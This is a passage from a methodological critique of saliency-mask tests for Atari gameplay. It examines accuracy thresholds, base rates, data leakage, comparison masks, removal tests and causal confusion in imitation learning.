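The human values for Freeway and Seaquest are upper limits. Accuracy in both games was at least 97% of its maximum at 0.02, the lowest rate tested, so fewer than nine cells might have been enough.

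In every one of the six games except Enduro, the predictor needed fewer cells for human play than for the agent's. Krauss and Yairi suggest that people look further down the road in Enduro than the agent does, perhaps because they react more slowly. This could explain why a mask for human play has to cover more of the road, but the researchers did not test this.

Most of the rates in the table fall between two tested rates, so they depend on the line drawn between those points. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in measured accuracy can change the resulting rate a lot. For example, if accuracy is 96.5% of its maximum at a rate of 0.04 and 97.5% at 0.08, a straight line between them crosses 97% at 0.06. If both measurements were half a point higher, the line would cross at 0.04, and if both were half a point lower, it would cross at 0.08. The agent's and the human rates for Enduro,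 0.065 and 0.078, differ by less than either of these 0.02 shifts.

### How much accuracy comes from guessing

A more serious problem with the 97% rule is that it credits a mask for accuracy that a predictor could reach without any features. Suppose one action makes up 80% of a recording, and a predictor scores 86% on full states and 84% on masked ones. The mask passes because it keeps 84/86, or 97.7%, of the accuracy. But always guessing the most common action would score 80%. The full state adds 6 points to that and the masked state adds 4, so the mask keeps only two thirds of the accuracy gained from seeing the screen.

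With b for the accuracy of always guessing the commonest action (the base rate), the share of the gain that a mask keeps is

(masked accuracy − b) / (full accuracy − b).

Zhang and colleagues report each game's base rate and the accuracy of an ordinary network that imitated the players from single frames. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the gain would remain if accuracy fell to exactly 97% of that network's score.

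| Game | Commonest action | Imitation network | Gain kept at 97% of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 40.6% | 42.6% | 36% |
| Freeway | 78.1% | 95.9% | 84% |
| MsPacman | 26.6% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Riverraid | 33.9% | 67.5% | 94% |
| Seaquest | 20.8% | 41.4% | 94% |
| Space Invaders | 28.5% | 42.1% | 91% |

A mask that just passes the rule keeps nearly all the accuracy the network gains from the screen in MsPacman, but could lose almost two thirds of that gain in Enduro. The Enduro loss is probably smaller, because Krauss and Yairi obtained higher accuracies for human play than Zhang and colleagues did. If their Enduro predictor reached 60%, a mask at the 97% threshold would keep 91% of the gain.

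Base rates can also reverse a comparison between people and agents. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, it loses 5% of its maximum, while the human player above, whose accuracy falls from 86% to 84%, loses 2.3%. The agent therefore looks about twice as sensitive to masking. But if the agent's most common action makes up only 40% of its play, masking removes a tenth of the agent's gain over always guessing the most common action, compared with a third of the human's. The twofold difference that Krauss and Yairi found might survive this correction, but checking that requires the base rates for both kinds of play.

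Krauss and Yairi made this correction in a later paper, *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026). They trained predictors on all 20 games with different kinds of information removed, and divided each change in accuracy by the difference between the comparison model's accuracy and the base rate, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common action. All six versions of their predictor scored above the base rate in every game. These predictors differ in design from those in the masking test, but the result makes it unlikely that the earlier predictors had learned only to guess.

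### Balanced accuracy and log loss

Balanced accuracy gives every action the same weight. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines it as the average, across classes, of the share of each class's cases that the model got right. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard warning that plain accuracy can be misleading. If 95% of cases are negative, a model that always answers "negative" scores 95%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

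The invented game with the 80% base rate shows what the extra measure can reveal. Suppose the test set has 100 states, and the player went up in 80 of them, stayed in 15 and went down in 5. The middle columns give the number of correct predictions.

| Predictor | Up (80) | Stay (15) | Down (5) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 33.3% |
| Masked states | 79 | 5 | 0 | 84% | 44.0% |
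| Full states | 78 | 6 | 2 | 86% | 59.2% |

The masked predictor is only 2 points behind in plain accuracy, but it is 15 points behind in balanced accuracy and keeps about 41% of the gain on that measure, mainly because it never correctly predicts "down". If the player goes down to escape danger, the mask may have hidden that danger.

Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it gives rare actions a lot of weight. The five "down" states affect the score as much as the 80 "up" states. If the player pressed "down" by mistake in one of the five, a predictor loses almost 7 points for not predicting it. Atari's 18 possible actions make this worse, since a player may use some of them only a few times. A tester should therefore report both the balanced score and how often each action occurs.

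Log loss uses the probabilities that the predictor assigns, and not just its top choice:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(aᵢ | masked state i).

Here p is the probability the predictor gave to the action the player took, and a lower loss is better. In the invented game, a predictor that always gave the three actions their overall frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5% would have a log loss of 0.61. Any reduction below that comes from information in the state. If masking lowers the predictor's confidence in its correct choices from 95% to 55% without changing its top choices, accuracy stays the same, but the loss on those states rises from 0.05 to 0.60.

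However, a single confident mistake can dominate the average log loss. If a predictor gives the player's action a probability of 0.001, that state alone adds 6.9 to the sum. Testers usually have to check that the probabilities are realistic before they compare log losses, especially for predictors trained on small datasets.

### Close calls and inconsistent players

In many states, two actions are almost equally good, but accuracy counts a mismatch between them as much as any other error. In their follow-up, Krauss and Yairi describe a moment in Riverraid when the plane is approaching both a refuelling station and a helicopter. The player slows down, but several actions are reasonable, and some of the predictors predict no button press. Their scoring also requires an exact match, so predicting "up" when the player pressed up and fire together counts as wrong.

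States where two actions are about equally good could explain part of the difference between people and agents. If 20% of states are like this and a person chooses between the two actions at random, a predictor will get at most half of those states right on average, so its accuracy can't exceed 90% on either full or masked states. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value will make the same choice every time it is in the same state, perhaps because of a few unimportant pixels. A predictor might learn to use those pixels and approach 100% when the whole screen is visible, but its accuracy would fall to 90% when most of the screen is hidden.

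Masking would then lower accuracy by 10 points for the agent and not at all for the person, although both masks kept everything that mattered for playing well. Strictly speaking, the agent's mask is insufficient, because pixels that were unimportant for playing well did determine its choices. But this would be a different finding from showing that the agent watches more of the game. If the agent's network outputs a value for every action, a tester could distinguish the two cases by redrawing the curve without the states in which the top two values are nearly equal.

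The general ceiling on accuracy in predicting human play is the probability of the player's most likely action in each state, averaged over all states. If a player goes left 60% of the time in a certain position, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time there. Mixing players can lower the ceiling further. Suppose two players play equally often, and in that position one always goes left and the other always goes right. A predictor that can't tell who is playing will be right only half the time, even though it could predict either player perfectly alone.

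The size of this effect in the six games is unclear. Krauss and Yairi say their analysis pools four players, but they note in their follow-up that the recordings of any one game come from only one to three of them. There they also grouped states by the probability their predictors gave to the player's action. In one group, with 17.5% of all states, this probability was only about 10%, which they tentatively attribute to lapses of attention or unsteady fingers. The players may have had good reasons for some of those actions that the six small networks didn't capture, so the group doesn't measure the ceiling directly.

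Showing a player the same saved state several times and recording how often the player chooses the same action would give a better estimate. If a player did so in 88% of cases, a masked accuracy of 84% would look much better than it does compared with 100%.

### Freeway

Freeway has by far the highest base rate of the six games. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single action accounts for 78.1% of human play, so always guessing that action is 81% as accurate as their imitation network. Nine cells were enough to pass the 97% rule for human play in Freeway, and it was the only game in which accuracy did not rise steadily with the activation rate.

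Revealing more of a state can't reduce the information in it, so if accuracy fell as more cells became visible, something else must have caused the drop. The predictor may have learned accidental patterns in the extra cells, or the curve may be so flat that small differences between training runs determine whether it rises or falls. A mask whose shape reveals the action could also make the sparse states easier to learn from than the full ones.

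The predictor can also exploit long runs of the same action. Zhang and colleagues noticed that players often hold a key down until they reach a subgoal, then release it and plan the next step. In Freeway, a player might hold "up" for most of a crossing. Each cell in Krauss and Yairi's grid summarizes four frames, so the cells around the chicken can show whether it has just been moving. A predictor could therefore guess that the player will repeat the last action. It would be right except at the few moments when the player starts or stops, which are when the cars matter most.

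If a recording of 1,000 states contains 40 changes of action, a predictor that always repeats the previous action is wrong at every change but still 96% accurate. A mask could therefore score very well while hiding every car on the road. The human CTR masks do mark cars during crossings, which is evidence against this extreme case, but the accuracy score alone doesn't rule it out.

Zhang and colleagues' network reached 95.9% from single frames, so a predictor given the whole screen doesn't need motion to do well. Motion might still make up for the missing cars when most of the screen is hidden. A tester could check this by scoring the predictor only on states where the action has just changed and comparing masked with full states there. Balanced accuracy and log loss would show whether the nine cells help predict the less common actions or mainly confirm the most common one.

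### When neighbouring frames fall on both sides of the split

All these scores are valid only if the test states are new to the predictor. Krauss and Yairi split their data at random by transition (a state, its action and what followed), which they list as a limitation of the study. If a state consists of four consecutive frames, it shares three of them with the next state. If 90% of the states are randomly assigned to training, 99% of test states have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, usually with the same action. Successive target gaze maps overlap even more, sharing 59 of their 60 gaze positions.

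A predictor can exploit this by identifying the moment and outputting the action it memorized from a twentieth of a second earlier or later. This would raise accuracy at every activation rate, but probably by different amounts. The full screen contains more information for identifying the moment, which would exaggerate the accuracy lost to masking. But nine cells still hold 288 numbers, easily enough to identify a moment even if the cells are irrelevant to the decision. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

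The split may also explain some of the improvement over the original dataset study. Krauss and Yairi think their predictors did better on human play because the predictors received stacked frames. But Zhang and colleagues advised users of the dataset to split the data before shuffling it, to avoid putting neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. If they also did this in their own study, their test was harder.

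Researchers in other fields have measured how much the split between training and test frames can affect scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tests a network that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting in a scene. On a standard measure of image quality, the network scored 17.65 dB when frames were split at random, 17.28 dB when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 dB on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the random-split score, because the same characters, materials and lights remained throughout a scene.

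*Comment on "No-Reference Video Quality Assessment"* (2020) describes a case in which frames from the same video had ended up in both the training and validation sets. After the videos were kept apart, a classifier averaged 46.5% on the test set, about 5 points above the 41.1% from always choosing the most common class.

In their follow-up, Krauss and Yairi assigned whole blocks of 50 states, at least 2.5 seconds of play, to either training or validation. This keeps most adjacent states in the same set, though blocks from one game session can still end up in both. Splitting by session would test whether the predictor works on a new session by a player it was trained on, and splitting by player would test whether it works for someone new. Both are possible in principle, because the information file for *Atari-HEAD* identifies each trial and player. However, each game has at most three players,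 so a split by player would give only a very rough estimate, and it is impossible for a game with only one.

### What six games can support

The paired t-test on the CTR and TIOA masks treats each game as one data point. Thousands of test states make the accuracy estimate for each game more precise but don't show how much the result would vary in other games. With six data points, the 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors on each side of the average difference, compared with just under 2 for a large sample. The test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed is also hard to check with so few points.

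The CTR advantage is still fairly well supported. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.019. If Krauss and Yairi had tested all four sparse rates, correcting for this by multiplying the one-sided p-value by four would still give only 0.037. The test can't correct for an error that affects every game in the same direction, such as an advantage from overlapping frames or from the shape of the masks.

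The evidence that human actions need fewer cells is weaker. If human and agent actions were equally likely to need fewer cells in each game, human actions would need fewer in at least five of six games about 11% of the time by chance. This calculation ignores the size of the differences, but those sizes are also uncertain because of the limits at 0.02 and the interpolation between tested rates. Each game also has only one agent, so a difference between people and agents in MsPacman might partly reflect that agent's habits.

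Testing more games would help with some of this, and the dataset already has recordings of 20. If the CTR advantage varied as much across all 20 games as it did across these six, the 95% interval would shrink from about 3 percentage points on each side to about 1.3.

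## Comparison masks and removal tests

The CTR mask did better than the gaze-based TIOA mask at the same size, but that doesn't show whether either mask is good. If nine cells chosen at random allowed 80% accuracy, a mask that allowed 84% would be only slightly better than a random one. Krauss and Yairi did not test a random or fixed mask at any of their activation rates.

The ten-cell game shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Each mask below keeps two of the ten cells, and the predictor knows which cells are visible and makes the best possible predictions from them. Always answering "left" scores 40%.

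| Two cells kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The middle cell of each row | 44% |
| Two random neighbouring cells | 55% |
| Any two random cells | 55% |
| The ball's and paddle's cells from a randomly drawn state | 56% |
| The top-left and bottom-right corners (the best fixed pair) | 68% |
| The paddle's cell and the one above it | 84% |
| The ball's and paddle's cells | 100% |

A saliency map that let a tester predict 84% of actions correctly would beat random cells by almost 30 percentage points, but the tester could get the same score just by following the paddle.

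### What each comparison rules out

Comparing with random cells tests whether almost any cells would work as well as the salient ones. On Krauss and Yairi's grid they might, because each cell also contains information about its surroundings. Random rankings did as well as several popular methods in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test, and random maps tied with the best method in two of the comparisons by Huber and colleagues.

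Comparing a mask with random connected patches tests whether the mask's shape explains its score. Neighbouring and scattered cells do equally well in the tiny game, but Song and colleagues found, using bird photographs, that scattering alone can make a large difference. The cells in a TIOA mask cluster, so the mask needs to be compared with random patches of similar shape.

Comparing a mask with a fixed centre region tests whether the mask does well only because important things tend to happen in the middle of the screen. Krauss and Yairi made this comparison in a different test, which measured how well masks overlap with predicted gaze. Random cells would score 1 on their scale. Human CTR maps averaged 3.75, and a central blob with the same number of cells averaged 2.92. The CTR maps scored higher in Freeway (5.57 to 1.68), but the blob scored higher in Enduro (5.05 to 3.36). Over the six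 games, the CTR maps' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.159).

The dataset's average mask keeps the same cells in every state, namely those the CTR network marks most often in a game. If it does as well as the CTR masks, the network may have learned only where things usually are. In the ten-cell game, all positions are equally common, so all ten cells tie in the average mask, and the table shows the best fixed pair instead. A tester could create a similarly strong baseline in Atari by training a single fixed mask to preserve action prediction.

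A region around the player's avatar may be the hardest comparison to beat. In Freeway, the cells around the chicken can reveal the player's last action. If those cells alone matched the CTR mask's accuracy, the cars on the map would have added nothing to the score. Krauss and Yairi point out that their gaze test had no avatar-centred comparison either.

A mask borrowed from another state has a realistic size and shape but is unrelated to the current state. If actions can be predicted nearly as well with borrowed masks as with the original ones, adapting the mask to each state adds little. The other state should come from a distant part of the recording, because masks from neighbouring frames are almost identical. A large drop in accuracy could occur because the borrowed mask hides relevant content or because the original mask's shape encoded the action. A tester would need the mask-only check,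 which predicts the action from the mask alone, to distinguish these explanations.

CTR masks vary in size, so a comparison mask should keep as many cells as the CTR mask keeps in the same state. The tester also has to train a new predictor for each comparison. Six comparisons at four rates in six games would take 144 predictors for human play. The earlier formula for the share of the gain still applies if the comparison mask's accuracy replaces the base rate. For example, if predictors reach 86% accuracy with full states, 84% with the CTR mask and 82% with the avatar region, the CTR mask recovers half of the accuracy lost with the avatar region.

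### Scrambling the weights

Comparison masks test a finished map, while a parameter-randomization check tests the method that made it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so if randomizing a policy's weights doesn't change the map, the map can't explain that policy.

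Besides the cumulative version that Huber and colleagues used, Adebayo and colleagues also randomized a single layer while leaving the others intact. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

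The outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network. The map's correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they counted the signs of the scores, but stayed high when they ignored them. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture itself shapes the map. This was especially clear for handwritten digits, where the background is zero. Many Atari games also have black backgrounds, so a map made this way could outline the ball and paddle even for an agent that had never learned to play.

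Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because new weights would produce a new set of random cells. Huber and colleagues use the check to identify methods that don't work, not to rank the rest. A change in the maps under randomization shows only that they depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further, inferring from a large change in its maps that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

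The check doesn't transfer directly to CTR maps. The CTR network learns from recordings, so scrambling an agent's weights after the recordings are made would leave its maps unchanged, and a human player has no weights to scramble. Another test by Adebayo and colleagues fits better. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A tester could shuffle the recorded actions and retrain the CTR network. If the new maps still marked the chicken and the cars, the marks might have little to do with the player's decisions. Some similarity would be unsurprising, though, because moving objects also help a network distinguish states and memorize them.

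### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

To find out whether a decision needed the features that a mask keeps, a tester has to remove them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined one score for keeping and one for removing. For an agent that gives each action a probability, let a be the action it prefers in the full state s. The scores become

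sufficiency = p(a | s) − p(a | marked features only)

comprehensiveness = p(a | s) − p(a | everything except the marked features).

Confusingly, a good map has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose an agent gives "right" a probability of 0.90 in the full state, 0.85 when only the ball and paddle are visible, and 0.30 when they are hidden. The sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.60. Either score can be negative, because masking sometimes makes a model more confident.

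DeYoung and colleagues feed the altered inputs to the original model without retraining it, and average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. For human play, the probabilities have to come from an action predictor.

They also scored random rankings, which changed how some results should be interpreted. When the task was to judge the outcome of clinical trials from published articles, attention weights agreed with the evidence that people had marked far better than random scores did, at 0.506 compared with 0.014, where 1 is perfect. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random scores. The attention maps were plausible, but removing the words they marked gave no sign that the model relied on those words. This may be partly because the model was poor at the task. In a fact-checking task, attention had a sufficiency score of 0.122, the same as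 random scores, while LIME had 0.014.

DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these scores to models that first select some of the text and then predict from the selection alone, because they considered such models inherently faithful. Jethani and colleagues' later results on selections that encode the answer are a good reason to test those models too.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the deletion and insertion tests that many later studies use. With K equal steps, and k running from 0 to K, the areas under the two curves are

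insertion = (1/(K + 1)) Σ p(a | first k steps visible, the rest hidden)

deletion = (1/(K + 1)) Σ p(a | first k steps hidden, the rest visible).

A good map has a high insertion area and a low deletion area. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred photograph, because a classifier might label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion they use a flat colour, because a good classifier can often identify what is in a small blurred region. Studies also differ in where they stop. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, so areas from different studies may not be comparable.

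*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) works out what a random ranking should score. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, the average curve for random rankings is a straight line between its endpoints. Features that matter in combination, like the ball and paddle, can bend that curve, which makes the straight line an unreliable baseline. But a random ranking still has equal insertion and deletion areas on average if both tests hide features in the same way, because both then show the model random sets of features of every size.

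The difference between the two areas should therefore be zero on average for random rankings. Poolpol and colleagues' results on breast scans fit this well. When they blocked patches from the transformer's attention, random rankings had an insertion area of 0.505 and a deletion area of 0.512. Grad-CAM's insertion area was 0.30 higher than its deletion area. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, ignoring the signs of the gradients, the difference shrank to 0.05. For games, this suggests also testing the chosen action with a map made for a different action.

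*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion curve and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion curve. It recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original.

*Saliency-R1* shows how much this can matter when the fraction is small. On its scale, a blank image scores 0 and the full image 100. When the model received only the top 5% of pixels from photographs in a captioning dataset, all seven methods scored between −0.12 and 0.06, about the same as a blank image. Removing the top 5% gave scores from 70.96 to 86.19, which separated the methods. The comparison includes no random map, so it is unclear whether the weaker methods beat chance. Krauss and Yairi train their predictors on sparse inputs, so those predictors should perform better on such inputs than this frozen model did.

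### A ball and its shadow

Removal tests work poorly when the input contains duplicated information. Suppose the ten-cell game has a third row, where the ball casts a shadow in its own column. The tester leaves the paddle visible and hides either the ball or the shadow by making its cell look empty, so that the mask itself doesn't reveal the ball's column.

Three agents choose the same actions when they see the full state. The ball agent follows the ball, the shadow agent follows the shadow, and the switching agent follows the ball, or the shadow if the ball is missing. Each agent treats an empty row as column 0, as in the earlier example. The table gives a retrained predictor's accuracy and how often each frozen agent's actions match its original ones.

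| Hidden | Retrained predictor | Ball agent | Shadow agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Shadow | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Both | 64% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

When the paddle is visible, either the ball or the shadow alone is enough for the predictor, so neither is necessary, regardless of which agent made the recording. Freezing the policies distinguishes the ball agent from the shadow agent, but the switching agent is harder to diagnose. It followed the ball in every full state, yet hiding the ball never changes its action. An unchanged action therefore does not prove that the agent ignored the hidden feature.

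Hiding both objects shows that the pair matters. A tester who doesn't know which features are duplicates would have to search for them, and a grid of 441 cells has 97,020 pairs. A deletion curve shows the pair's effect early only if the map ranks both objects highly, and the CTR network's penalty on mask size favours marking only one. Its maps could therefore do badly on removal tests and still meet Krauss and Yairi's definition of decision-relevant features, which requires only sufficiency. Krauss and Yairi didn't run a removal test with action predictors, though they used inverted masks when training new agents.

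### Masking a robot's visual tokens layer by layer

A tester can also remove information partway through a network. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, did this with three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 1,500 recorded robot trajectories, they used an object detector to locate the robot arm, the object it was handling and the area where the two met. They then set a fraction of the tokens for these regions to zero, one layer at a time, left the other image tokens unchanged, and let the remaining layers compute the movement.

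Robot movements are continuous, so requiring exact matches would be too strict. Luo and colleagues instead used the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements. In all three models, masking the early layers raised the error substantially. The effect shrank with depth, and at the deepest layers even removing all of these tokens changed the error only slightly.

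Luo and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers underuse task-relevant visual information, but the duplicate problem suggests another explanation. By that depth, the tokens that produce the movement may already contain the relevant information from the image tokens. Removing the image tokens would then have little effect, even if the visual information were still guiding the robot.

The early-layer result needs a comparison that zeroes the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image. Luo and colleagues describe no such test, so some of the error may come from zeroing tokens in general. Comparing the movements the model predicts with and without masking would also measure the effect of masking more directly than comparing the masked prediction with the recording.

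They then fed features from a second vision network into the last 16 layers of one model. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 65.5% to 88%, while adding the same features at the input gave only 73%. This is good evidence that the deeper layers can use new visual information, but they might benefit from it even if they were already making full use of the visual information they had.

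For this addition, Luo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which tokens to keep. Attention from the action tokens gave the 88%, attention from the instruction gave 84%, and the second network's summary of the whole image gave 65.5%, no better than the original model. With 200 trials per version, the 22.5-point difference between the first and third is very unlikely to be chance, though the 4-point difference between the first two easily could be.

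### Combining keep and remove results

In the table below, a keep score is high if it is close to the accuracy on full states and well above the accuracy with comparison masks of the same size. A drop is large if it is much larger than the drop from removing the same number of random features. The examples assume a retrained predictor.

| Keep only the marked features | Remove the marked features | Conclusion supported | Example |
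|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Large drop | The marked features are sufficient, and the rest can't replace them | Ball and paddle, with no shadow |
| High score | Little or no drop | The marked features are sufficient, but the rest contains the same information | Ball, with a shadow and the paddle always visible |
| Low score | Large drop | The marked features are needed, but only work together with others | Paddle alone |
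| Low score | Little or no drop | The test gives no support for the map | An empty corner |

With a frozen policy, unfamiliar input can also cause a low keep score or a large drop. Krauss and Yairi's human masks preserve 97% of full accuracy with few cells. If comparison masks of the same size did clearly worse, the human masks would belong in one of the first two rows, but only a removal test could determine which one.

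## Whether the player used the retained features

The masking test measures whether a feature predicts the player's action, meaning that a model guesses the action better when it receives the feature. The test doesn't show whether the player attended to the feature, either by looking at it or by having it in mind. It also doesn't show whether the feature caused the action, meaning that the player would have acted differently if only that feature had been different. Because a recording of play lists what the player did but not why, even a mask that passed every keep and removal test could mark features that the player ignored.

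Suppose a Freeway player moves up when the next lane is clear and waits when a car is coming. The player watches the road and knows where the chicken is without looking at it. A recording of 200 states might contain these cases:

| Chicken's recent motion | Next lane | Player's action | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Clear | Up | 115 |
| Still | Blocked | Wait | 80 |
| Moving | Blocked | Wait | 3 |
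| Still | Clear | Up | 2 |

A predictor that receives only the cells around the chicken can infer the last action from the chicken's motion and repeat it, which is correct in 195 of the 200 states. This 97.5% accuracy passes Krauss and Yairi's 97% rule, even if the full screen allows 100%. Yet the player ignored the chicken's motion and based all 200 moves on the cars. Hiding the cars lowers the predictor's accuracy by 2.5 points.

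The same player might also watch something that has no effect on the next move, such as a car in a distant lane.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An action predictor becomes a policy when its output controls the game. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and they have often found that a clone can predict an expert's actions well and still play badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

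De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the experts were trained agents, by printing a number for the previous action on each frame. In Pong, the clones that received the number had a lower error on held-out recordings than the clones that didn't, but earned less reward when they played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which clones that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than clones that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better), but had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

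The accuracy score in a masking test is the same kind of measurement as the held-out error in these experiments. A mask that kept the printed number would score higher than one that hid it. A mask network trained to preserve action prediction, such as the CTR network, would learn to keep the number.

A feature can predict an expert's action well without causing it. In MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the expert's choice depended on two variables describing the car, and de Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a third. Taken alone, the two true causes carried 0.707 and 0.377 bits of information about the next action, while the previous action carried 0.654. A map that ranked the three variables by how well each predicts the action would place the previous action above a true cause.

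A common statistical remedy is to check whether a variable still adds information once the previous state and action are known, but it failed here. The two causes dropped to 0.019 and 0.013 bits, and the previous action to 0.027. The true value for the previous action is zero because it is already known, so the causes could not be distinguished from estimation error. This happened because the previous state and action almost completely determine the current state. The preceding frames and the player's input likewise determine much of an Atari screen.

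Their remedy begins much like a masking test. They train one network on states with random sets of factors hidden, and give it the list of hidden factors as input. Choosing among the sets requires evidence that the recordings don't contain, so they either let the network play with each set and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in selected states. In Pong, the set they chose by reward left the ball and paddles visible and hid the printed number.

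### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that when a clone relies on the wrong feature, that feature is usually the previous action. They expect copying when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the recent observations reveal the last one. In their example, a driver waits at a red light. A clone that always repeats the previous action predicts every recorded action correctly except the one when the light turns green, but it never drives off when it controls the car.

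To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In a hopping task, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the clones than for the expert. Clones whose actions were more predictable tended to earn less reward. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

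Krauss and Yairi's human data meet both conditions for copying, because players often hold a key down and the stacked frames show motion. To reduce the risk, they keep only every fourth frame of the human recordings, which makes successive actions somewhat less alike, and switch off score displays and other interface elements. Neither step removes the motion of the player's own character.

They also considered training their mask network to infer each action from the states before and after it. They decided against this because the network would pick up all evidence of the action, whereas they wanted features that came before the decision and probably influenced it. But the four-frame stack still reveals the previous action, which is often the same as the current one.

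Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, repeated the printed-action experiment with people as the experts. They recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. Clones trained on frames with the previous action printed on them scored lower in every game. Four of the games are also in Krauss and Yairi's study:

| Game | Clone's score, normal frames | Clone's score, previous action shown | Change |
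|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 1,958.9 | 1,435.1 | −27% |
| Seaquest | 506.3 | 405.8 | −20% |
| Enduro | 318.7 | 291.0 | −9% |
| Freeway | 22.43 | 22.14 | −1% |

Freeway may have changed so little because a clone that simply keeps pressing "up" does well there anyway.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new play because clones trained on *Atari-HEAD*, the dataset Krauss and Yairi use, had scored poorly in preliminary experiments. They suggest that the dataset's players may not have been good enough. But Guo and colleagues report that those players scored about 35 times as high as the humans in earlier reinforcement learning papers. If the players were that good, the copying could also explain the clones' poor scores, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't report testing this.

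How much a network copies past actions also depends on its design. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) compares robot policies that output one best action with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The first type repeated past actions more than the human demonstrators did. In the diffusion policies, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. A predictor's reliance on past actions is therefore poor evidence that the player relied on them.

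A tester can estimate how much copying the previous action could contribute to a mask's score by training another predictor that receives only that action. If this predictor is nearly as accurate as the masked predictor, the mask's high score doesn't require any other information about the game.

### Is it a causal problem?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, something that influences both what is on screen now and what the expert does next. Spencer and colleagues reply that in these experiments the learner can observe all the variables, so nothing is confounded. They argue that plain cloning would succeed with unlimited data covering every kind of situation and a network able to represent the expert's policy. They attribute its failures to limited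 data or limited networks, made worse by feedback. For example, a clone that brakes by mistake then observes that it has just braked, so it brakes again and ends up in situations that the recordings barely cover.

This explains well why clones fail, but it offers little reassurance to someone interpreting a mask. In the Freeway table, only the five states in the last two rows distinguish a player who watches the road from one who repeats the last move. More data would include more of these states, and a predictor given the full screen would learn to use the road. But a sparse mask might still leave out the cars, because marking the chicken alone takes fewer cells and lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points.

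Spencer and colleagues also point out that a good policy often has to depend on its past actions, for instance to move smoothly. People act on earlier decisions too, as when a player decides to hold "up" until the chicken is across. But the player remembers the decision and doesn't need to infer it from the chicken's motion, so the motion is still only evidence of what caused the player's action.

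Researchers disagree about what to call the problem, and there is still no general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a persistent risk of imitation learning under either name, and notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert. In the robot system it describes, copying an input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

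### How well the masks match gaze

Eye tracking offers evidence about attention that doesn't come from the actions. Krauss and Yairi compare their CTR maps with the gaze predicted by the TIOA network. They first round each CTR map to zeros and ones. With mᵢ for the mask value of cell i, m̄ for the average mask value, and gᵢ for the cell's share of the predicted gaze, the score for one state is

alignment = (1/m̄) × Σ mᵢgᵢ.

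The sum is the share of gaze that falls on the kept cells. Dividing it by m̄, the share expected if the cells were chosen at random, gives the score. If nine of the 441 cells hold 7.65% of the predicted gaze, the score is 0.0765/(9/441), or 3.75.

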